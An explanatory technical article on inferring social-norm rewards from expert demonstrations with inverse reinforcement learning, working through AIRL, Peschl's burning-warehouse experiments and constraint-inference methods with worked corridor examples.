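# Learning social norms from an expert's demonstrations and combining them with a task reward

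## Rewards, demonstrations and social norms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical score for each action and, over many attempts, shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go at a superhuman level and to cut the energy use of data centres. It works well when the designer can write down a score for everything that matters, which is easy for a board game but hard in most other settings. For example, a designer who builds a robot to fetch milk will reward it for fetching the milk, but may well forget to penalise it for running over a baby on the kitchen floor, because people avoid this without being told.

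One remedy is to teach the program the missing rule by example. The program observes an expert, a person or another program that follows the rule. It infers a second score that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains on both scores together.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The agent is the program being trained, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the environment is in some state. For a robot on a grid, the state is the position of the robot and every other object. The agent picks one action from a fixed list. The environment then moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number.

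Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, models the problem in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

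A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives each action a probability in each state. Running a policy from start to finish produces a sequence of states and actions, a trajectory. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

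The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99 for about 90 per cent. Designers who care about long-run performance usually set γ close to 1. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the agent is trained to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

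The reward that the designer writes down for the agent's main job is the task reward, r_P. Some papers call it the primary reward.

### What the reward leaves out

The return includes only rewards, so if two policies collect the same task reward, the training procedure has no basis for favoring one over the other, whatever their other effects. If a harmful policy reaches the goal one step sooner, it gets a higher return.

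In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) simulated this kind of omission. A robot starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and has to reach milk in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies lie in between, five of them crying. The robot hurts a quiet baby by entering its cell, but comforts a crying one. The reward is +20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, regardless of what happens to the babies.

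The shortest route takes 18 steps, and there are 48,620 such routes. All of them earn the same return, so an agent trained on this reward has no reason to prefer a route that hurts nobody over one that crosses several babies. When avoiding a baby requires a detour, the harmful route earns a higher return. Without discounting, a 20-step route around the baby earns two points less than an 18-step route through it.

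Peschl gives a similar example of a delivery robot that destroys objects in its way to deliver sooner. Both robots do well on the rewards their designers wrote, and a better optimiser would only find the harmful shortcut more reliably.

### What counts as a social norm

The working definition of a social norm here is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow whatever goal they are pursuing. The two parts of this definition come from different sources.

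"Shared expectation" comes from philosophy and social science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as informal rules that rest on shared expectations about what people should or should not do in a given type of situation. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, a norm depends on two beliefs, that other people behave this way and that other people think one ought to. The second half, "whatever goal", comes from engineering. Wu and Lin consider only ethical decisions that do not depend on the agent's task, such as helping an injured person or not hitting an animal while driving. People do these things whether they are jogging, shopping or out for a stroll, so a norm can be learned from someone who is busy with something else.

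A norm differs from a habit. In some societies nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but the Stanford entry does not count this as a norm, because people would continue even if their neighbours stopped. A norm can also exist where the matching behaviour is absent. The entry cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the kill. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity, and an observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that no such norm existed.

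Personal preferences are also distinct from social norms, since people's own views can differ from what they believe others think. In one study the entry describes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The entry reports that the beliefs that affect behaviour are often those about what other people expect.

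Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that the state sets legal rules explicitly, specifying whom they bind and the penalty for breaking them. Social norms are often unspoken, much less specific, and without a clear date of origin. There is also no simple way to amend a norm deliberately, as a legislature can amend a statute. Setman and Kelly (2020) mention the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which is both a norm and a law, as well as rules that no statute contains, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

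Bicchieri separates social norms from moral ones, which people treat as binding regardless of what others do. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a passable excuse for breaking a social norm, but no such excuse works for harming the innocent. By that test, "do not harm bystanders" is a moral norm, and so, arguably, is "rescue people from a fire". The engineering papers use "norm" for both. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) lists laws, social norms and moral values as separate sources of constraints on an agent, but applies the same method to whatever the demonstrations contain. This section follows that looser usage.

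### Acts that a norm requires and acts that it forbids

Some norms require an act, such as helping a lost person, and others forbid one, such as breaking a vase. Wu and Lin call these positive and negative ethical decisions. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) put both into one simulation, where an agent with packages to deliver can also perform what they call active behaviours (helping people and cleaning dirty tiles) and passive ones (avoiding stepping on vases).

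A required act, such as helping someone, takes time away from delivering, but obeying a prohibition may take no extra time if an equally short route leads around the vase. A demonstration shows the expert's helpful acts directly. It shows a prohibition only through the absence of broken vases, which could also mean that the expert never went near one. Bicchieri similarly remarks that norms against gratuitous harm are so ingrained in people that we notice their force only when someone violates one.

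### The burning warehouse

Peschl's thesis illustrates the problem with a small test world, a 6 × 6 grid that represents a warehouse on fire. A fire extinguisher sits in the bottom right corner. Six workers are lost at random positions and cannot get out unless the agent picks them up. An episode lasts 75 steps. At each step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, interact with one of the four neighbouring cells to rescue a worker, for example, or do nothing.

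The task reward is +0.1 for each step the agent spends on the extinguisher's cell. Rescuing a worker earns nothing.

Under this reward the best policy is to walk straight to the corner and stay there. Even from the opposite corner the walk takes ten moves, which leaves about 65 steps on the extinguisher and an undiscounted return of about 6.5. A rescue that takes the agent away for eight steps lowers that return by 0.8, so the reward penalises every rescue that takes time. The conflict is mild, though, since Peschl chose 75 steps so that an agent that plays well can save all six workers and still have time for the extinguisher.

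Rescue would be easy to score, for example with +1 per worker saved. Peschl accepts this, but treats the reward as something the designer cannot write down so that he can check what the agent learns against a known right answer. He also uses the hidden reward to produce the expert, which in the thesis is another program, trained to save workers and ignore the extinguisher. The warehouse experiment can therefore show whether a method recovers a norm that someone could have specified, but not whether it would recover one that nobody can specify.

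The set-up varies slightly between publications. In a two-page conference abstract from earlier the same year, *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl (2021) gave the agent 100 steps, let the workers wander, and used ten human demonstrations. The 2022 paper keeps the 75-step version and renames it "Emergency".

### Why show a norm instead of writing it down

Wu and Lin give two reasons against adding a missing norm to the reward. Someone would have to list every situation that might raise an ethical question and assign a sensible number to each, which is a lot of work if it is possible at all. The right conduct also depends on circumstances, so a rule written for one setting may be wrong in another. In their example, the designer of a supermarket robot wants to work on finding items and checking out, without also having to plan for lost children, wet floors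 and elderly customers who need help.

Social norms are easier to demonstrate than to specify. People often can't state the norms they follow, but they follow them every day, so there is plenty of behaviour to record. Wu and Lin add that the people recorded need not be doing the agent's job. Recordings of shoppers in a particular supermarket are hard to get, but people walking around a shopping district show the same courtesies and are much easier to record.

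This approach assumes that most people behave well most of the time. That is reasonable for norms such as not stepping on babies, but less reasonable for some others. The Stanford entry notes that many social norms are harmful, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities. An agent that learns from people who follow such a norm will learn that norm too. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a technique for learning values does not determine which values an agent ought to have.

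Imitation learning trains a policy to behave as the expert does, without a hand-written reward. In the warehouse, a perfect imitator would rescue all six workers but neglect the fire, because the expert neglected it and the demonstrations show nothing about the extinguisher. The imitator would do this whether the expert ignored the task or was unable to do it.

Noothigattu and colleagues raise further difficulties. Demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at earning reward. Some parts of the environment are too dangerous for demonstrations, or too dull to justify paying for them. The agent may also find ways of combining task and norm that no demonstrator thought of. Peschl illustrates this last point with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which a program would have been unlikely to find by learning from human games alone. Imitation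 also tends to fail when the task changes, because the copied behaviour was learned for the old task.

In this line of research, the designer writes the task reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that find a reward function to explain observed behaviour, produces a norm reward, f, from the expert's demonstrations. The agent then trains on a combination of the two rewards, and the expert never has to know how to do the task.

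### A short history

Wu and Lin, at National Taiwan University, published a method called "ethics shaping" in late 2017. It adds bonuses and penalties to the task reward wherever the agent's choices differ sharply from what people typically do. Their "human" data were synthetic random walks that obeyed the ethical rule 95 per cent of the time.

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues at IBM Research and Carnegie Mellon University built an agent that learns one policy from demonstrations and another from the task reward. A third component chooses between the two policies at every step. They tested the agent on the video game Pac-Man.

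Both methods relied on small worlds or on hand-prepared descriptions of the state. In an abstract of May 2021, Peschl described the work as extending both methods to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks work from a raw description of the grid. The thesis followed in October, reporting the warehouse experiments in full and adding another method, Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, or MORAL. Peschl published MORAL in a 2022 paper with Frans Oliehoek, Arkady Zgonnikov and Luciano Siebert. MORAL learns a separate reward from each of several experts, who may disagree, and a user then sets the balance between these rewards by comparing pairs of the agent's trajectories.

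## Inferring a norm reward from one expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the expert's behaviour, but behaviour alone never determines a unique reward. As Peschl points out, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any set of demonstrations. A method therefore has to assume something about how the expert's choices depend on the reward.

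The most widely used assumption comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the expert as good but not perfect. Trajectories with a higher return are more likely, and worse ones remain possible. In an environment without chance events, the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along τ. Z, the normalising sum, adds up exp(R) over every possible trajectory, so that the probabilities total one. Each extra point of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. If the environment involves chance, the formula also multiplies in the probability of each transition.

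The exponential distribution above follows from the maximum-entropy principle. Suppose an observer knows only some averages from the demonstrations, such as the average number of bystanders hit per trip. Many probability distributions over trajectories would produce those averages. The principle selects the most spread-out one, since any other would build in a preference for particular trajectories that the data do not support. The same model also describes an expert who maximises the return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

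The method then fits the reward by maximum likelihood, a standard statistical technique. It looks for the reward that gives the recorded demonstrations the highest probability under the model.

### A corridor with two routes

Take a corridor with a bystander standing in it. The expert can walk straight through the bystander, or take a longer route around. Call the returns of the two routes R(through) and R(around), and the gap between them Δ = R(around) − R(through). The model gives

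P(around) = exp(R(around)) / (exp(R(around)) + exp(R(through))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Only the gap counts, so adding five points to both routes changes nothing.

Suppose the expert goes around in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The probability of this record is proportional to P⁹ × (1 − P), which is highest at P = 0.9. The corresponding gap is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The single lapse limits the strength of the inferred preference but does not refute the norm.

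If all 10 demonstrations go around, the probability of the record is P¹⁰, which keeps rising as P approaches 1. A larger gap therefore always fits better, and no finite gap is best. In practice, designers have to limit the gap, and one common method is regularisation, a penalty on large values. With a penalty of ½Δ², the best gap for this record is about 1.6. With a penalty one tenth as strong, it is about 3.4. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the designer's choice of penalty.

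The size of the gap therefore depends on how consistent the expert is and how strongly the designer restrains the estimate, so it doesn't measure how bad it is to hit a bystander. An expert who slips once in a hundred trips yields a gap of ln 99, about 4.6, even if that expert cares no more about bystanders than one who slips once in ten. Small samples add uncertainty. A nine-to-one record could easily come from an expert who goes around the bystander 80 per cent of the time, whose true gap is 1.4, or from one who does so 97 per cent of the time, whose true gap is 3.5.

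The estimate also depends on how many routes the model counts. The exponential model predicts an even split between two equally good routes, but *LESS is More* (2020) criticises it by showing that adding two near-copies of the right-hand route makes it predict that people will go right more often. In the corridor, if the map contains three almost identical ways around the bystander, the model predicts that an expert with no preference will go around on three trips in four. The same nine-to-one record then implies a gap of ln 3, about 1.1, which is half the earlier figure.

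### Why the normalising sum is hard to compute

A program usually finds the best reward by small corrections. For each quantity that the reward depends on, the correction is

(average in the demonstrations) − (average that the model predicts)

In the corridor, the expert goes around in 90 per cent of the demonstrations. With a starting gap of zero, the model predicts 50 per cent, so the program raises the gap until the prediction also reaches 90. The demonstrated average is easy to compute from the recordings, but the predicted average requires Z because it is taken over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

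Z has two terms in the corridor, but in the burning warehouse the agent chooses among nine actions at each of 75 steps, which gives 9⁷⁵, or roughly 4 × 10⁷¹, sequences of actions from each starting position. A program need not list them all, because trajectories that pass through the same state can share part of the calculation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an exact algorithm for the original model that learned rewards better than approximate algorithms did and could process a large set of recordings of drivers. Exact calculation is therefore more practical than people often assume, but the computation required still grows with the number of states. The warehouse has tens of millions of states, because the agent can be in any of 36 cells and there are about two million arrangements of the workers still waiting. The program would have to repeat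 the calculation after every correction to the reward.

The alternative is to train an agent on the current reward and use its trajectories to estimate what the model predicts. In 2016 Chelsea Finn and colleagues developed such a method, guided cost learning. They then showed theoretically that it could be recast as training two networks against each other, one that produces trajectories and a classifier trained to distinguish them from the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this version in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it worked badly. The classifier, which judged whole trajectories, overfitted and gave the agent a poor signal to learn from. Given 50 demonstrations per task, the method learned only the simplest of four control tasks, a swinging pendulum.

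### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine changed the contest so that the classifier judges one step at a time. They called the result adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, and it is the method behind all the warehouse experiments. It repeats three operations:

1. The agent acts for a number of episodes under its current policy.
2. The classifier receives steps from the expert and steps from the agent, and training improves its ability to tell them apart.
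3. The agent receives a reward for each step that looks like the expert's, and updates its policy.

The classifier, which the papers call a discriminator, outputs the probability that the expert took action a in state s:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take action a in state s. This value is already known, so training the classifier only adjusts f, a neural network that gives each step a score. D is above one half when exp(f) is larger than π(a | s).

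Training minimises the usual loss for a two-way classifier:

loss = −(average of log D over the expert's steps) − (average of log(1 − D) over the agent's steps)

An expert's step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

The agent's reward for a step is log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D gives

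log D = f − log(exp(f) + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp(f) + π)

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π

In the corridor example, the choice of route can be treated as a single action. If the agent starts out choosing at random and the expert goes around 90 per cent of the time, the best classifier gives "around" a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), about 0.64, and "through" 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), about 0.17. To produce those outputs, f must be ln 0.9 for going around and ln 0.1 for going through. The difference is ln 9, the same as under maximum likelihood. The agent's reward is about +0.59 for going around and −1.61 for going through, so it starts to go around more often. Once it does so 90 per cent of the time, D is one half and the reward is zero for both routes, so learning stops.

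The agent goes around only 90 per cent of the time because of the term −log π, without which an agent with the same f would go around every time. The term gives a larger reward for actions that the agent rarely takes, so it has the same role as the bonus for unpredictability in the maximum-entropy model.

Peschl's thesis prints the agent's reward as log D + log(1 − D), but the plus sign is a misprint for a minus. With a plus, a step would get the same reward whether the classifier gave it a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of coming from the expert, so the reward would not favour the expert's behaviour. The 2022 paper by Peschl and colleagues has the correct sign. Fu and colleagues have the sign right in their algorithm and proof, but reverse it in their summary of the earlier whole-trajectory version.

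Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method related to AIRL, lets the classifier take any form. When GAIL succeeds, its classifier outputs one half everywhere, and nothing in it can serve as a reward. AIRL's classifier also ends up at one half, but this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability for each action. The function f therefore holds the information about the expert, and the designer can keep it and discard the rest. Despite the restriction on its classifier, AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL on Fu and colleagues' four control tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. A simulated four-legged robot scored 1,239 with AIRL and 1,359 with GAIL, against 1,538 for the expert.

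Fu and colleagues also prove that the classifier's corrections to f match those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning if the agent's policy is optimal for the current f. In practice, training alternates between partial updates to the agent and the classifier, so the policy always lags somewhat behind f and the match is only approximate.

### Splitting the score into a state reward and a shaping term

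At the end of training, f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action. This is usable as a reward but closely tied to the place where the expert acted. In the corridor, it rewards turning left at the junction, because the way around the bystander is on the left. If the bystander moves to the left-hand passage, an agent trained on this reward will walk into them.

A better reward would attach to the state: being on the bystander's cell is bad, wherever that cell is. Fu and colleagues therefore build f from two networks:

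f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

The first, g, is the reward for being in a state. The second, h, measures how much reward the expert can still expect from that state. A step towards a lost worker rescues nobody, but it leads to a state with a higher h, and this difference can account for the step without any change to g. The h terms together are called a shaping term. Along a trajectory, each value of h is added once and subtracted once, so, apart from discounting, everything cancels except the first and last values. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such a term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

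The split makes g equal to the expert's real reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the real reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. Fu and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 16 states and recovered the real reward. When they changed the environment, the reward learned by a version without the restriction produced behaviour barely better than random.

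They also tried two harder changes. In a maze, they moved a wall to block the old path. Only AIRL with a reward on states consistently led the agent to the goal. Then they disabled two legs of the four-legged robot. An agent that relearned to walk from the AIRL reward scored 130, while the policy that GAIL had copied scored −59 and did not move forward. The learned reward therefore carried over, but the agent scored less than half of the 316 reached by an agent trained on the real reward.

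Peschl uses the same two networks for the warehouse but keeps the whole of f as the norm reward, rather than g alone. He adopts the split to stay close to the original program, not to obtain a reward on states only, so the guarantee about g does not extend to his norm reward. The guarantee would not fit the warehouse neatly anyway, because the hidden reward there is given for an act, the rescue. A reward on states can express that only indirectly, for example by scoring every state lower while workers are still waiting.

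### Why every episode has the same length

In the thesis version of the warehouse, an episode always runs for 75 steps, even if the agent rescues everyone early. Peschl fixes the length to avoid a bias in the learned reward, citing 2018 work by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues.

The bias comes from the constant that the method leaves undetermined. Suppose training produces a reward that is one point too high at every step. If all episodes last 75 steps, every trajectory gains 75 points, and their ranking stays the same. If episodes instead ended with the last rescue, longer ones would gain more, and the agent could collect the extra points by leaving one worker in the burning building until the final step. A reward one point too low would push the agent to end the episode as fast as possible, and neither behaviour would reflect what the expert did.

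### How many demonstrations the warehouse needs

Peschl tested how much data AIRL needs. He trained the expert program to act with some randomness to imitate human inconsistency. He then recorded sets of 10, 50, 500 and 2,000 demonstrations from this one expert and ran AIRL on each set with three random seeds, for three million steps per run.

With every set of demonstrations, the agent learned to save close to six workers per episode, so by this measure 10 demonstrations were enough. That is striking for so little data, especially as much of each recording has nothing to do with the norm. In an example from the thesis, the expert rescues all six workers in about the first 24 steps and then moves at random.

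However, the number of rescues measures the agent that trained alongside the classifier, and Peschl warns that it does not show how good the learned reward is. To assess the reward, he tracked how often the classifier was right. If the agent behaves just like the expert, the classifier should do no better than chance.

With 10 or 50 demonstrations, the classifier did far better, and still identified the agent's steps almost perfectly when the agent behaved very much like the expert. Peschl concludes that the classifier had memorised the demonstrations. This was easy because ten demonstrations contain only 750 steps, while the classifier has more than 260,000 adjustable weights between its hidden layers. The workers also start in new random positions in each episode, so the classifier could recognise the ten recorded layouts and attribute every other layout to the agent.

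With 500 demonstrations, accuracy on the agent's steps fell to the ideal 50 per cent. Accuracy on the expert's steps stayed somewhat above 50 per cent even with 2,000 demonstrations, so some memorising remained.

Memorising also distorted the size of the reward. Learned rewards were larger in absolute terms when there were fewer demonstrations, and with small sets they varied widely between seeds even though the demonstrations were the same. When a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, a more extreme f always fits better, as in the corridor example, where the observer saw 10 trips out of 10 go around. The final value of f then depends on the details of training. The classifier gives an agent's step a probability of 0.001 when f − log π is about −6.9. Over 75 such steps this adds up to about −520, for an agent that may be doing nothing wrong.

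The scale of this reward does not affect an agent that trains on it alone, because multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best. The scale matters once the designer adds a task reward with its own scale, so Peschl later normalises the learned reward. He also mentions two known remedies for the memorising, regularisation and compressing the state description, but uses neither because the imitation is already good enough for his purposes.

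Peschl's May 2021 abstract used ten human demonstrations, but the classifier in the thesis memorised its data when trained on that many. The 2022 paper used 50 for the same warehouse. For the larger delivery world, Peschl recorded 1,000 demonstrations per expert and cut the classifier's learning rate to a tenth of its previous value to limit overfitting.

The test conditions also favoured AIRL. The expert was a program with the same network design and the same kind of training as the learner. It was nearly optimal, and its behaviour was random in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes. Peschl expects human demonstrations to differ only slightly from synthetic ones in such a simple world, but he notes that this difference has affected results in simulated locomotion. Three seeds are enough to show that the scale of the reward is unstable, but not to estimate how unstable it is. In his closing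 discussion, Peschl calls the reliance on AIRL arguably the main drawback of his approach, because AIRL needs a lot of training and often produces badly shaped rewards.

### Newer work on learning from demonstrations

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) notes that adversarial methods such as AIRL tend to learn unstably. It mentions one existing remedy, an information bottleneck, which limits how much information can pass through the classifier. This should make it harder for the classifier to memorise ten warehouse layouts. The paper instead explores using membership functions, the graded categories of fuzzy logic, as the learned score.

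*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds direct supervision from the expert's data to the contest, so that training does not depend on the classifier alone. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the adversarial approach to language models. The method learns from expert examples to score the steps of a written argument, without a program to check the answers or people to compare them. The learned scorer then helps to train the model, rank its answers and locate weak points in them.

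It is unclear whether any of this improves on AIRL for learning norms. Better control or reasoning would not show that a norm reward has become more stable. A direct test would repeat Peschl's experiment with ten demonstrations and many seeds, and compare the scale of the learned rewards as well as the number of rescues.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reduces the number of demonstrations, by choosing the environments in which the expert gives them. It builds on findings that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward the expert is following. The paper provides algorithms for picking those environments, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need. This approach suits cases where the environment is easy to rearrange and the expert's time is limited. For example, a researcher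 can easily move the walls in a simulated warehouse, but cannot rearrange a real street when recording shoppers there.

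## What one expert's behaviour cannot settle

AIRL can find a reward that makes an agent act much as the expert did. To treat that reward as a norm, a designer has to accept a further argument, which rests on four premises:

1. The expert keeps the norm.
2. The expert's other aims are known, or they have no effect on the recorded behaviour.
3. The demonstrations cover the situations in which the norm matters.
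4. Other people share the expert's conduct, so it is not a personal quirk.

If all four premises are true, any behaviour that the expert's other aims don't explain comes from the norm. But a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly even if any of the premises is false, so a good fit is not evidence that they are true. Even if all four are true, several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well.

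### Different rewards for the same behaviour

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) notes that infinitely many rewards may make the same policy optimal. The most trivial case is the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. The maximum-entropy model excludes the zero reward in the corridor, because with that reward it would predict an even split between the routes, and the expert goes around nine times in ten. It does not exclude shaping terms, which move reward from one step of a trajectory to another without changing which policy is best.

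For example, one reward might subtract 2.2 when the agent steps onto the bystander's cell, while another might subtract 2.2 only when it steps off. Both give the same total for every complete trip down the corridor, so the expert's behaviour fits both. But if an agent's task ends when it collects a parcel on that cell, the first reward still penalises the collision and the second doesn't, because the agent has no need to step off.

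Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an earlier theorem to show how large this freedom is. Pick any number v(s) for each state. With an entropy bonus of weight one, the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the possible next states)

makes the expert's policy π optimal. Setting every v(s) to zero gives log π, the score that AIRL's classifier ideally learns. One expert thus leaves as many free numbers as there are states, which in the burning warehouse means tens of millions. This does little harm while the agent stays in the expert's environment, even after the designer adds a task reward, because shaping terms do not affect the best policy there. The harm comes when the layout or the task changes, as with the parcel.

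### The cost of the detour

Shaping is a formal ambiguity, but the expert's other aims cause a more ordinary one. The gap of 2.2 between the two routes covers everything that distinguishes them, and the bystander may be only part of it. Suppose the longer route also costs the expert 1.0 in effort, and call the penalty for hitting the bystander p. Then

R(around) − R(through) = −1.0 − (−p) = p − 1.0 = 2.2

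so p is about 3.2. An observer who sees only the chosen routes cannot tell this expert from one who finds the detour effortless and has a penalty of 2.2, or from one who finds it very tiring (3.0) and has a penalty of 5.2. It is also possible that the expert has no norm at all and simply enjoys the view from the longer route, at a value of 2.2.

The difference matters when a detour reduces the agent's task reward by a different amount than the expert's. For example, if the detour reduces a slow robot's reward by 2.5, the robot does better to go through the bystander when the penalty is 2.2, but around when it is 3.2.

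Even if we know the effort, the expert's behaviour doesn't determine the penalty. Scobee and Sastry's version of the model includes a parameter β for how closely the expert sticks to the best choice, and we can infer only the product of β and the gap from behaviour. If β is 2 instead of 1, the same record implies that the gap, p − 1.0, is 1.1, so the penalty is 2.1.

### Experts with no task, and crowds with many

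Peschl avoids the problem because his warehouse expert aims only to rescue, so an observer doesn't have to separate any concern for the fire from its behaviour. This is easy to arrange when the expert is a program, but a human firefighter gets tired, wants to get out and probably cares about the extinguisher too.

If the expert did care about the extinguisher, the inferred reward would include part of the task reward. Suppose it were r_P + r_N, where r_P is the task reward and r_N is the true norm. A designer who then added the task reward with equal weight would train the agent on 2·r_P + r_N, giving the task twice the intended influence.

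Wu and Lin instead call for data from many people with diverse goals, to minimise biases unrelated to ethics. The different goals should roughly cancel out, leaving the ethical conduct that Wu and Lin assume most people share.

Pooling cancels only what differs between people, though. Nearly everyone dislikes a detour, so even if a crowd went around the bystander 90 per cent of the time, the estimated penalty would still be too low. Most people also avoid puddles and keep to the pavement, so a rule that flags acts people hardly ever do would flag stepping in a puddle or leaving the pavement. Wu and Lin's experiments could not reveal this problem, because the simulated people walked at random and had no shared tastes that a method could mistake for ethics.

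### Inferring what the expert avoided

Constraint inference instead assumes that the observer already knows the task reward and that the expert is pursuing it. The observer then looks for acts that the task would have rewarded but the expert avoided.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion occupies it. The agent's training simulator has no lion, so an agent that maximises its reward there learns to take the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper one. An observer who knows that both are trying to reach the goal quickly can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, but not what it is.

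Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They keep the maximum-entropy model, but fix R as the known task reward and add a set C of forbidden states, actions or features of the environment:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise

Z(C) now sums only over the permitted trajectories. Forbidding something that appears in no demonstration makes Z(C) smaller and therefore makes every demonstration more probable. The best candidate is the one that removes the most probability, which is whatever an agent with only the task in mind would have been most likely to do. The algorithm runs as follows:

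1. Start with nothing forbidden.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share of trajectories that would include it if the agent followed the task reward and the prohibitions found so far.
3. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration, and select the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much closer this prohibition would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations. The measure is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another.
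5. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the prohibition and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the corridor, suppose the task reward is 1.0 lower for the detour than for the direct route, and all ten demonstrations take the detour. An expert following only the task reward would walk straight through on 73 per cent of trips. Forbidding the bystander's cell raises the predicted share of detours from 27 to 100 per cent and reduces the KL divergence by about 1.3. This reduction exceeds the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry mostly use, so the algorithm adds the prohibition.

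If we add a third route that the expert also never takes, with a penalty of 5.0 for its length, the model predicts it on fewer than 2 per cent of trips once the bystander's cell is off limits. Forbidding this route would improve the match by only about 0.02, so the algorithm stops. The route's length already explains why the expert avoids it, so a norm is needed only to explain why the expert avoids the shorter route.

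Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The prohibitions it selected were all real, but it missed at least one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor that they divided into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three empty squares. To obtain the task reward, they had first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle. This accounts for the expert's other aims, such as avoiding detours, because the first recording already reflects them. The method is harder to use for a social norm, because researchers cannot remove people's reluctance to walk into each other.

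Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is permitted, so the method can handle continuous movement. They trained it on a simulated four-legged robot that could walk backwards more easily than forwards but was not allowed into the region behind it. A rival method based on GAIL learned to respect this limit equally well. They then transferred both sets of learned prohibitions to a robot with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot with a different task. Only the agents that used the prohibitions from Anwar and colleagues' method reached expert-level reward. Those that used the GAIL-based method's prohibitions broke no rules but earned less than agents that ignored the rules, which suggests that those prohibitions were far too broad. Matching the expert in the original environment therefore did not show that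 either method had learned the right rule.

All of this depends on the task reward being right. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, which is why researchers generally assume that the reward is known. If the corridor expert enjoys the view along their chosen route and the task reward leaves this out, the algorithm will forbid the other route, whether or not anybody is standing there. Constraint inference cannot check whether the task reward has left out any of the expert's aims.

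### A prohibition or a strong dislike

It is also unclear whether the expert would never do the avoided act or merely dislikes it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two paths, worth 10 and 9 points, in which the expert always takes the second. An observer could infer that the first path is forbidden or that it carries a penalty a little over one point, say 1.5, since both explanations predict the same behaviour.

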